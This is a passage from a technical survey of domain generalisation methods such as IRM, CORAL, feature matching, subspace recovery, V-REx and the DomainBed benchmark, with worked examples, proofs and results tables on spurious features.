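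The true threshold appears to be one domain higher than stated. The proof requires a certain ratio of means and variances to differ between domains, and with exactly d_s + 1 domains it never does. The guarantee can then fail, as in this example with one spurious feature and two domains. The invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in both domains. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 2 in the first domain, and mean 3 and variance 5 in the second. The sum of the two features therefore has mean 2 and variance 3 in the first domain, and mean 4 and variance 6 in the second, so its optimal weight is 4/3 in both. A classifier using the sum is right 88% of the time in the first domain and 95% in the second, compared with 84% for one using the invariant feature alone. Solutions like this exist only for some means and variances, so d_s + 1 domains may still be enough in a particular problem.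 With d_s + 2 domains, the ratio fails to differ only by coincidence.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and adding the spurious ones raised it to 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six domains, IRM mostly did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the relation was reversed. With more than six, IRM came close to the invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

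#### Non-linear representations

In the linear case, each new domain removes some of the misleading solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this need not happen when the representation can be any function of the input. As a counterexample, they construct a predictor that behaves differently in different regions of the input space.

For each training domain, the construction centres a large ball on the average spurious features of each of the two labels. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them. The classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose.

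In many dimensions, nearly all examples from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 10. If the balls have a radius of 14.1, then by the theorem at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside them. The predictor therefore agrees with the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data. Its IRM penalty comes only from the examples outside the balls and is proportional to the square of their share, so it is tiny. A training set of 100,000 examples would probably contain no examples outside the balls.

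If a new domain's centres are 20 away from all the old ones, an example must lie at least 5.9 standard deviations from its own mean, in the direction of a particular ball, to land inside that ball. The probability of this is about 2 in a billion, so the predictor behaves like ERM on almost the whole domain. If the spurious features there are also strongly related to the label, but in the opposite direction, the theorem implies that the predictor's error is above 97%.

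Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can guarantee generalisation only if the training domains roughly cover the space of possible domains, in which case ERM would probably do well too. The proof shows that a predictor with this switch exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and a real network may have no tendency to learn one. The predictor would also incur little CORAL penalty, because its features have almost the same distribution in every training domain. No penalty computed only from training data can rule it out without further restricting the representation, so this result is a weak reason to prefer CORAL to IRM.

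### Matching features with fewer domains

For linear representations, matching has an advantage. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove in *Iterative Feature Matching* that a matching algorithm can find the invariant features with far fewer domains than there are spurious features.

They keep the linear version of the Gaussian model but change the covariance of the spurious features. In each domain it is an arbitrary matrix of limited size plus a random matrix GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The random part makes it very unlikely that a spurious direction looks the same in many domains. Their algorithm, IFM, works in rounds:

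1. Divide the training domains into separate groups.
2. In the first group, compute the average of XXᵀ for each label in every domain. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions on which these averages agree across the group, and discard all other directions.
3. Do the same with the next group, using only the directions that are left. Stop when their number equals the number of invariant features, which one must know in advance.
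4. Train an ordinary classifier on the remaining features.

The invariant features agree in every group of domains, so each round keeps them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a set of k spurious directions can agree across at most about d_s/k domains, so a small group is enough to remove at least half of the remaining spurious directions. If there are 1,000 spurious features at the start, about ten rounds of halving remove them all. Each round needs new domains because the remaining directions were chosen to agree on the old ones.

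Chen and colleagues summarise the total number of domains as proportional to log d_s. In their detailed lemma, the size of each group can also grow with log d_s, so the proof as written gives a total closer to (log d_s)². That is still far below d_s when d_s is large, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many domains a real problem needs.

Matching covariances has an advantage over IRM because each domain supplies more constraints. For k features, requiring one classifier to be optimal gives k equations per domain, whereas a covariance matrix has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries to match. Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still fail with the random covariances. If there are at most d_s domains and their means are linearly independent, some purely spurious feature has the same optimal classifier in every domain. Each domain's optimality condition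 again describes an ellipsoid through the origin, and they prove that these ellipsoids must also meet at a second point. ERM can also do worse than chance in their model when the spurious means are reversed.

#### Does the guarantee cover CORAL?

Chen and colleagues present their theorem as support for feature matching in general, but list three differences between IFM and CORAL. CORAL does not require perpendicular directions of unit length, so it can lower its penalty by shrinking features. It trains the classifier while matching features, whereas IFM matches features first. It also normally compares all the domains at a single layer, instead of using new domains for each of several layers.

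IFM also compares examples with the same label, while the benchmark versions of CORAL pool examples across labels. This makes no difference in the model as stated, because the two classes have exactly opposite means. The average of XXᵀ is therefore the same for both classes, and with balanced labels it equals the pooled covariance. The difference would matter if the class proportions varied between domains.

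The assumption of random covariances matters more. The colour in Colored MNIST violates it, because a feature coded as +1 or −1 has an average square of 1 in every domain. IFM could therefore keep the colour and discard the digit, just as CORAL can.

Chen and colleagues trained models on 3 to 15 domains, using data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features and 1,000 examples per domain. IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains, and CORAL also did better than ERM and IRM. They then added a row of 28 noisy pixels to images of handwritten digits. The average noise depended on the digit during training but not at test time, and its covariance varied across 12 domains. IFM by itself would not have found useful features in these images, so the researchers tested versions of CORAL that match features within each class at one or more layers. The table shows test accuracy in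 per cent for networks with different numbers of features per layer.

| Method | One layer (24) | Three layers (128, 50, 24) | Three layers (24, 24, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 59.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| CORAL, every layer, separate domains | 69.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| CORAL, every layer, all domains | 69.1 | 77.9 | 70.4 |

Matching at every layer helped most when each layer was narrower than the last, as in IFM. The proof requires separate domains for each layer, but using them was no more accurate than using all the domains at every layer.

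The comparison with IRM is less convincing. Chen and colleagues tried values of λ only up to 100, and IRM gave almost the same results as ERM. In Example 1, a λ of 1,000 still left a sizeable weight on the effect, so the penalty may have been too weak. They also chose the settings for every method by test accuracy, which real domain generalisation does not allow.

### Computing the invariant directions directly

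If the data follow the Gaussian model, the invariant directions can be found without training with a penalty. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, compute them from the statistics of one class and then train an ordinary linear classifier on them. Neither step has the non-convexity that makes IRM hard to train.

The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, uses class means. Among examples with label 1, the mean of the invariant features is the same in every domain, so any difference between two domains' means must lie in a spurious direction. ISR-Mean finds all the directions in which the means vary and removes them. It needs at least d_s + 1 domains, because it takes d_s + 1 points to span d_s directions. IRM needs about the same number, but ISR-Mean makes no assumption about the variances.

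ISR-Cov uses class covariances instead. In the model, subtracting one domain's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves a multiple of the spurious part. Two domains are enough if their spurious variances differ.

The earlier example with two spurious features shows the difference if we add an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 as the first coordinate. The class means in the two domains are (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3), which differ by (0, 1, −2). This reveals only one of the two spurious directions, so ISR-Mean needs a third domain. The covariance matrices are diag(1, 1, 1) and diag(1, 2, 2), and these two domains are enough to identify the invariant feature because their difference, diag(0, 1, 1), has a single zero on the diagonal.

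Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features. ISR-Mean consistently matched the best invariant predictor with more than five domains. ISR-Cov did so with two or more domains when the variances differed. On some tasks, IRM needed more domains than ISR-Mean to match that predictor.

Whether two domains are enough depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues describe a similar two-domain method for their own version of the model and call it extremely brittle. If the covariance of an invariant feature also changes slightly, the subtraction no longer gives zero. With limited data it never gives exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues combine results from several pairs of domains.

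*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the approach to more than two classes. The means of each class can reveal different spurious directions, so the number of domains needed falls to about d_s/k + 1 for k classes. With 90 spurious features and ten classes, that is 10 domains instead of 91. The regression version still needs d_s + 1 domains.

Wang and colleagues also applied their two algorithms to features from trained neural networks, replacing only the last layer. They used three datasets with a known shortcut: the background in pictures of water birds and land birds (Waterbirds), gender in a hair-colour task (CelebA), and negation words in a task on whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). They treated each value of the shortcut as a domain, so each dataset had two domains. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst combination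 of label and shortcut, for networks trained with ERM.

| Dataset | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |

These are large gains, though on CelebA ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. When the original network came from GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group directly, the gains were at most about 3 points and in one case slightly negative. The experiments do not test the theorem for ISR-Mean, since two domains would be enough only if there were a single spurious direction. They also do not test generalisation to new domains, because the test data contain the same backgrounds or attributes as the training data, and the domain labels identify the shortcut for the algorithm.

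### Theories that do not assume a particular model

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same collection, and that some permitted classifier has an error of at most τ − α in all of them. It makes no assumption about which features are invariant. The aim is to find a classifier whose error stays below τ in nearly every new domain.

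The number of training domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, G, which is the size of the largest shattered set of domains. A set is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some permitted classifier has an error below τ − α in every domain of one part and above τ in every domain of the other. If G is large, low error in some domains is little evidence of low error in the rest.

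Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, Dwork and colleagues prove that after n training domains, the share of domains with an error above τ is at most about

G log²n / n.

They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches it. With G = 10, keeping the share below 5% takes on the order of 200 domains, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. G can be much smaller, and it is 1 if all the domains are similar enough in a certain sense. It cannot greatly exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way.

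The guarantee applies to training that minimises the error in the worst training domain. Ordinary ERM can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no error in half of the domains and 50% in the other half. ERM chooses the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

Dwork and colleagues do not analyse CORAL or IRM. Restricting the permitted classifiers can only lower G, so a penalty could in principle reduce the number of domains needed, as long as it leaves a good classifier available. But both penalties exclude classifiers based on the training domains, and the theorem assumes a set of classifiers fixed beforehand. The theorem also uses random test domains, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues choose test domains that reverse the spurious correlations. Such domains may be so rare in the collection that the guarantee can hold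 even for a classifier that fails in them.

Real domains also contain limited data. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a minimum number of examples per domain of the form

a/E + b,

where E is the number of training domains, and a and b depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the classifiers. More domains would reduce the examples needed from each, but never below b.

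The theorem behind this formula cannot hold as generally as stated. It is meant to allow a different best classifier in each domain, and it bounds how much worse a single classifier does on the training data. But suppose two domains have exactly opposite labels for the same inputs. Each domain has a perfect classifier, but any single classifier has an average error of 50%. This error stays the same as the number of examples grows, while the bound tends to zero. The proof wrongly assumes that the best single classifier is at least as good, on average, as the best classifier for each domain. The formula is therefore unreliable in just those cases where the domains disagree about the right prediction.

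Zheng's bound for new domains adds a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which training cannot reduce. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) has the same kind of term. It studies a penalty on the size of the predictor, which limits how much the predictor can depend on any one training domain. Unlike CORAL and IRM, this penalty does not compare the domains with each other.

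## Why does the practical IRM penalty miss invariances, and can it be repaired?

Adding training domains does not fix every failure of IRM. IRMv1 replaces the full IRM condition with a test of a single derivative per domain, which a predictor can pass without being invariant. The test also stops distinguishing invariant predictors from others once a large network has memorised the training labels. Even where the test works, a strong penalty can push the model towards giving every input the same output.

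### A scalar classifier is too weak a test

Full IRM requires that no other classifier on the same features, however complicated, does better in any training domain. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the output by some number other than 1 would help. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the gap in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a version of Colored MNIST with two inputs.

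The label Y, the digit group X₁ and the colour X₂ are each +1 or −1. The digit group agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The loss is half the squared error.

For a predictor f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the IRMv1 derivative is zero when E[f²] = E[fY]. If b is the correlation between colour and label (0.6 and 0.5 in the two training domains), this becomes

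w₁² + w₂² + 1.6b·w₁w₂ = 0.8w₁ + b·w₂.

Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves 1.6w₁w₂ = w₂, which holds if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 0.625. Setting w₂ = 0 gives the zero predictor and the digit rule 0.8X₁. Setting w₁ = 0.625 gives w₂ = ±0.331, and these two predictors use the colour. They still pass the test for every value of b, so adding more domains of this kind would not rule them out.

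| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss, training domain 1 | Loss, training domain 2 | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the test domain, but the predictor they give has a loss of 0.30.)

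IRMv1 selects the predictor that uses colour because that predictor has a lower training loss than the digit rule. It relies on colour more than ERM does, and this reliance grows as λ rises. This harms only the model's confidence, because all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answer as the digit rule and so are right 90% of the time in every domain.

The predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ has four possible outputs, one for each combination of digit and colour. A non-linear classifier would expose the problem because it could correct each output separately. When digit and colour are both +1, the output is 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first training domain and 0.93 in the second. When the digit is +1 and the colour −1, the output is 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second. The first output is too high and the second too low. Rescaling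 all outputs by the same number would reduce one error and increase the other, and these effects cancel, so the derivative is zero. Full IRM rejects the predictor because the average label for a given output differs between the domains.

With squared error, the extra solutions exist when the digit agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time. With cross-entropy, a similar failure appears above about 92%. The digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time in the original Colored MNIST, so the experiment in which IRM succeeded could not have revealed the flaw.

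Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digit images with the 90% digit and the two colour strengths above. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM, whereas the theory predicts that it would do worse. IRMv1 did more visibly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour in separate branches and colour was the stable feature.

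### The right invariance can still give a poor predictor

Replacing the scalar with a richer classifier would not solve every problem. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. Either input alone therefore gives an invariant predictor, but using both does not, because the average label given the pair changes between domains.

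X₁ and X₂ differ in how often they are informative. X₁ is zero a third of the time in every domain, while how often X₂ is zero varies by domain. Suppose X₂ is zero in 13% of cases in one training domain and 23% in the other. The rule 0.3X₂ then has losses of 0.461 and 0.466, against 0.470 for 0.3X₁, so IRM selects 0.3X₂. In a new domain where X₂ is nearly always zero, the loss of this rule rises to about 0.5, the same as always answering zero.

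Two training domains are almost always enough here to identify every invariant predictor, so the failure isn't caused by having too few domains. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM would choose X₁ if it also required the joint distribution of features and label to stay the same. CORAL's penalty also favours X₁, because the variance of X₂ changes across domains and that of X₁ does not. But Kamath and colleagues consider the joint requirement too strict in general, since no representation can meet it when the label proportions change.

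### Comparing the domains directly

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the scalar test's weakness to comparing E[fY] with E[f²] only within each domain. For the predictor that uses colour in the two-input example, both quantities are 0.70 in the first domain and 0.67 in the second, so the test passes even though the relation to the label has changed.

Their alternative, MRI-v1, requires E[fY] to be the same in all domains. In the example this means

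0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂,

so w₂ must be zero. The condition is linear in the weights, which leaves a single minimum instead of several. Huh and Baidya prove that for linear predictors it removes every spurious feature if there are more training domains than spurious features and the features' relations to the label vary enough.

MRI-v1 is a weak form of matching within each class, and it adds the assumption that the labels and the stable features have the same distribution in every domain. Example 1, in which X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y, breaks this assumption because the variance of Y changes. There, E[fY] equals σ²(w₁ + 2w₂), which is the same at σ² = 10 and 20 only if w₁ = −2w₂. Every such predictor is uncorrelated with Y, so the best one is Ŷ = 0. MRI-v1 therefore discards the true cause, which IRMv1 keeps.

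### Memorised labels leave nothing to penalise

The calculations so far use exact averages over each domain, but a network is trained on a finite sample. A large network can fit that sample so closely that the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero, whether or not its features are invariant.

In the original Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit, so the best digit-only predictor has an average cross-entropy of 0.56. Suppose a network gives every training image a score of 10 in favour of its recorded label. Its loss is about 0.00005, the IRMv1 derivative in each domain has magnitude of about 0.00045, and the summed penalty is 0.0000004. The digit-only predictor would have the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ exceeded about 2.7 million. At a score of 20, λ would have to exceed 300 trillion.

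A network that can memorise its training images can use colour for most of them and memorise the exceptions. It then relies on colour for new images. Computing the derivative on two independent batches does not help, because the network has memorised both. CORAL also offers little protection if it acts on the scores, because with balanced labels, scores of +10 and −10 are equally common in both domains.

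SparseIRM (2022) limits how much of the network can be active, which leaves less capacity for memorising. Lai and Wang list it among the attempts to make IRM more robust. Bayesian IRM evaluates the penalty over a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single fitted one, so a lucky fit has less influence on the penalty.

Averaging over classifiers can help if the last layer is memorising the training labels. If the representation already encodes each label, the relation between features and labels is the same in every training domain, and no distribution over classifiers will reveal a difference between them. Limiting capacity can still help in that case, but too tight a limit may remove the digit and keep the colour, because colour is much simpler to compute.

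### How a large penalty leads to a constant output

A model that gives every input a score of zero has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, because multiplying the score by any number leaves it unchanged. Its binary cross-entropy is ln 2, about 0.69, because it assigns each class a probability of one half.

With λ = 10,000, the IRMv1 objective on Colored MNIST is 151 for the best colour-only predictor, 1.39 for a constant predictor and 1.12 for the digit rule. Moving from the colour-only predictor to the constant one achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, and the model can do this just by shrinking its scores towards zero.

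Moving away from zero is harder. As the model raises its digit scores from zero, the objective falls very slightly until they reach 0.0002, then climbs to about 83 before falling to 1.12 at a score of 1.10. Gradient descent along this path would therefore stop at 0.0002. The climb disappears at λ = 10, but a λ that small does not give the digit rule a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution.

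Huh and Baidya saw networks end up near zero in practice. They compared the usual penalty method with the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which minimises

average loss + μ Σ cₑ² + Σ νₑcₑ,

where cₑ is the IRMv1 derivative in domain e. Training repeatedly adds the remaining violation cₑ to the multiplier νₑ, so pressure builds up for as long as the condition fails. The method can therefore enforce the condition with a moderate μ of around 10, whereas the penalty method needs a weight that grows without limit.

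The experiments used two datasets, Colored MNIST and Shape-Texture. In this version of Colored MNIST, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Shape-Texture contains images made of coarse and fine waves, and the direction of the fine waves is the shortcut. The table gives test loss and accuracy for one choice of settings. The last row shows ordinary training on data in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

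| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, 90% digit | Shape-Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44, 10% | 0.73, 80% | 1.16, 50% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69, 23% | 0.69, 52% | 0.69, 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69, 66% | 0.47, 91% | 0.51, 77% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64, 65% | 0.29, 90% | 0.47, 86% |
| ERM without the shortcut | 0.58, 74% | 0.24, 94% | 0.47, 86% |

The penalty method also gave a training loss of 0.69 on all three datasets. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 73% in training but 23% at test time, so the model's tiny remaining scores still mostly followed the colour.

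The augmented Lagrangian method fixed the collapse but not the weak test. On the version with the 90% digit, IRMv1 reached 91% accuracy, but its loss rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 at test time. This fits the two-input example, where the model gives the right answers with the wrong confidence. Huh and Baidya conclude that accuracy alone can hide a failure of invariance.

#### Delaying the penalty

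As a precaution, IRM is often trained with little or no penalty at first. Kamath and colleagues used the same ranges of settings as Arjovsky and colleagues for their Colored MNIST runs, which lasted 501 steps. They set λ to 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, then abruptly raised it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Training with the strong penalty therefore starts from features close to those of ERM.

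The network then has some useful features by the time the penalty becomes strong, and the penalty only has to select among them. This can work, as IRM's 66.9% in the original test shows, but it is not reliable. Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 often collapsed to zero even when they applied the penalty only late in training. The approach also depends on ERM having learned the stable feature at all, which is less certain when the shortcut is much easier to learn.

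#### Two objectives instead of one

Another proposal, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), treats the loss and the penalty as two separate objectives. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model improves one objective without worsening the other. The constant predictor is not Pareto optimal on Colored MNIST, because the digit rule also has zero penalty and has a lower loss.

This gives a reason to reject the constant once training has found something better, but it does not remove the barrier. Wherever gradient descent on the weighted sum gets stuck, the gradients of the loss and the weighted penalty are exactly opposite, so no small step can lower both. An algorithm that must improve both objectives at every step would therefore also stop there. To get past the barrier, an algorithm has to let the penalty rise for a while.

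#### Limited data and small batches

With limited data, the constant predictor can even be the correct solution of the penalised problem. Kamath and colleagues take three domains in which the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they change these rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and shift the colour strengths by up to half a percentage point. Errors of this size are typical of samples of about 7,500 examples. No useful predictor now meets the scalar condition exactly in all three domains, so the exact version of the problem returns the zero predictor. At small λ, IRMv1 gives almost the same solution as before, but as λ increases it switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

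The digit rule 0.5X₁ now has a summed penalty of 0.000051, while the zero predictor has no penalty but a summed loss 0.374 higher. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 7,300, which explains the switch. A suitable λ has to grow with the amount of data, and there is no known principled way to choose it.

Small batches make this worse if the code squares a single noisy estimate of the derivative instead of multiplying two independent ones. For the digit-only predictor on Colored MNIST, the average estimated penalty from batches of n examples per domain is about 0.45/n, though the true penalty is zero. The constant predictor has no such noise, so at λ = 10,000 the digit-only predictor would have a lower average objective than the constant only if each batch had more than about 17,000 examples per domain. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using the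 whole training set at every step, which is feasible for small images but not for most large datasets.

### Why the penalty is weak when a feature first appears

Wang and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper borrows Landau's theory of phase transitions from physics, explain how these penalties affect a feature that the model has barely begun to use. In their simplest model, a feature X contributes βX to the prediction, and β = wθ is the product of a weight in the representation and a weight in the classifier. Let cₑ = E[XY] and qₑ = E[X²] in domain e. The IRMv1 penalty is then the average over domains of

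(qₑβ² − cₑβ)² = cₑ²β² − 2cₑqₑβ³ + qₑ²β⁴.

Since β is a product of two weights, the penalty's leading term is of fourth order in them. The part of the prediction loss that rewards using the feature, −cₑwθ, is of second order, as is weight decay, (μ/2)(w² + θ²), which pulls the weights towards zero. Close enough to zero, the penalty is therefore negligible at any fixed λ. The weights start to grow if the average of cₑ exceeds μ in absolute value, and IRMv1 cannot prevent this even when the feature is a shortcut.

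A second-order penalty can stop the growth altogether. In an example from Wang and colleagues, with a signal of 0.5 and weight decay of 0.2, the feature's final contribution β is 0.133 without a penalty. A second-order penalty of strength 1.05 reduces it to exactly zero. A fourth-order penalty of the same strength leaves 0.091, and one of strength 100 still leaves 0.003.

The benchmark version of CORAL also matches means, which adds a second-order term, so it can remove a feature whose mean varies between domains. The original CORAL loss, which compares only covariances, is of fourth order like IRMv1.

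A penalty that can remove features is risky when data are scarce, because even a stable feature's sample mean differs slightly between domains. With 256 examples per domain and λ = 100, these differences added about 2.9 to the pull on the stable feature's representation weight, compared with 0.2 from weight decay. With 8,192 examples, they added only 0.05. The stable feature therefore weakened earlier when there was less data.

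Another weakness of the leading IRMv1 term is that its coefficient, the average of cₑ², depends on how predictive a feature is and not on whether the relation varies. With digit and colour coded as ±1, the coefficient on the original Colored MNIST is 0.25 for the digit and 0.50 for the colour, so IRMv1 penalises both near zero. It begins to favour the digit only when β is large enough for the other terms to cancel the first, which also shows why a model at zero tends to stay there.

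### IRM games: enforcing the condition without a penalty

IRM games give each domain its own classifier, train these classifiers in turn, and predict with their average. This avoids both the scalar test and λ. Ahuja and colleagues allow the classifiers to be non-linear.

Their proof that a stable outcome is an invariant predictor is short. Suppose there are n domains and some classifier v would serve one of them better than the current average. That domain could make the average equal to v by replacing its own classifier with n times v, minus the sum of the other domains' classifiers. In a stable outcome, no domain can do better by changing its classifier, so no such v exists and the average is already optimal for every domain.

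The proof does not show that training reaches such an outcome, and no known method guarantees it for games of this kind. In the experiments, accuracy eventually began to oscillate. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the model alternated between about 88% training accuracy, when it relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly used it. The two domains' classifiers kept increasing their weights on colour in opposite directions.

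This is to be expected in the simpler version of the method, which feeds the full input to the classifiers. The best prediction from shape and colour together differs between the domains, so no single classifier on the full input is optimal in both, and the game cannot settle. Ahuja and colleagues prove that using the full input loses no invariant predictors, but only compared with representations that keep all the information, and IRM needs one here that discards the colour.

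They stopped training when accuracy was in its lower phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works if one knows that the more accurate phase relies on the shortcut. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs. The best possible result is 75% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Game, full input | Game, learned representation | IRMv1 |
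|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Coloured simple shapes | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST with noise patches | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |

The games gave more consistent results than IRMv1, but their average was clearly higher on only one dataset. On the simple shapes, all three methods had close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

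### Adding an information bottleneck

In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues added an information bottleneck to IRM. It is meant to remove features that even the full IRM condition does not exclude, such as brightness in the earlier example.

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) develop a version of this idea in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* by adding a multiple of H(Z | Y) to the IRMv1 objective. This conditional entropy measures how much the features Z vary among examples with the same label Y.

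Their theorem considers a feature Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp that mixes a stable and a spurious part. The parts are independent given the label, and Z and both parts have variance 1 given the label, so a² + b² = 1. An inequality from information theory then gives

H(Z | Y) ≥ a²H(Z_inv | Y) + b²H(Z_sp | Y).

If the stable part has the lower entropy, the minimum is at b = 0, and a suitable limit on H(Z | Y) leaves only the stable part.

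The result depends on that last assumption. In the shape and brightness example, the label determines the shape, so the shape's conditional entropy is zero and the extra term correctly favours it. In Colored MNIST, the conditional entropy is 0.81 bits for the digit and 0.61 for the colour, so the term favours the colour. If both parts are normally distributed given the label and have equal variances, their entropies are equal and the theorem does not apply.

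Huh and Baidya tested the 2021 bottleneck method on Shape-Texture, where a quarter of the images had a coarse-wave direction unrelated to the label. It did much worse than MRI-v1. However, the method was designed for cases where the stable features completely determine the label, which this experiment did not test.

### V-REx: requiring equal losses

*Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops the question of whether a classifier is optimal. It penalises differences in how well the model does:

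Σ Rₑ + λ Var(R₁, …, R_n),

where Rₑ is the loss in domain e and Var is the variance across the n training domains.

This penalty detects the predictor that IRMv1 misses in the two-input example, because that predictor's losses in the training domains differ (0.151 and 0.167), while the digit rule has a loss of 0.18 in both. The digit rule has the lowest loss of all linear predictors with equal losses in the training domains, so V-REx chooses it when λ is large enough. However, the variance for the ERM predictor is only 0.00003, so λ must exceed about 1,600 before the digit rule has a lower objective than the ERM predictor. V-REx also favours X₁ in the example where both inputs are invariant, because only X₁ gives the same loss in every domain.

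Lai and Wang prove that V-REx extends from a finite list of domains to a continuous range of them. They prove a similar result for IRMv1, but with more assumptions, including that the features are already uncorrelated with the domain, which is close to what IRM is supposed to achieve.

V-REx pushes losses to be equal across domains, which is the wrong target when some domains are harder to predict than others. In Example 1, the variance of the losses is 25 for the true cause X₁ but about 0.0004 for the ERM predictor. Unlike IRMv1, V-REx therefore penalises the cause far more than the shortcut.

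Wang and colleagues show that this difference matters from the moment a feature first appears. If always answering zero gives the same loss in every domain, the leading V-REx term is proportional to the variance of cₑ. On Colored MNIST that variance is 0 for the digit and 0.01 for the colour, so V-REx leaves the stable feature alone from the start. If the baseline losses differ, V-REx gains a second-order term that can encourage a feature to grow. In Example 1 this term encourages both inputs, X₂ twice as strongly as X₁.

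## Which method does better on benchmarks with naturally different domains?

In the small examples, one can check whether a penalty removes the spurious feature, because that feature is known by construction. Nobody has a full list of the spurious features in photographs from wildlife cameras or tissue slides from hospitals, so benchmarks on such data can only measure how well a trained model predicts in a domain it has not seen.

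### DomainBed

Earlier papers on domain generalisation used different networks and datasets, and some did not report how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run every method under the same conditions. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2021 covers 14 methods and seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST has three domains that differ in how colour relates to the label.
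- Rotated MNIST has handwritten digits turned by six different angles.
- PACS has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS has five kinds of object in photographs from four older collections.
- Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four image styles.
- TerraIncognita has animals photographed by wildlife cameras at four locations.
- DomainNet, by far the largest, has about 587,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

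The procedure is the same for every method and every test domain:

1. Hold out the test domain. Split every domain into a larger part (80%) for training or final testing and a smaller part for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and λ. The range for λ is 0.1 to 10 for CORAL and 0.1 to 100,000 for IRM.
3. Train a model with each combination, and select one by its accuracy on validation data.
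4. Do all of this three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits. Report the mean and its standard error.

For one method on PACS, this requires training at least 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 models, and the whole study required 58,000. On all but the two MNIST datasets, training starts from a ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

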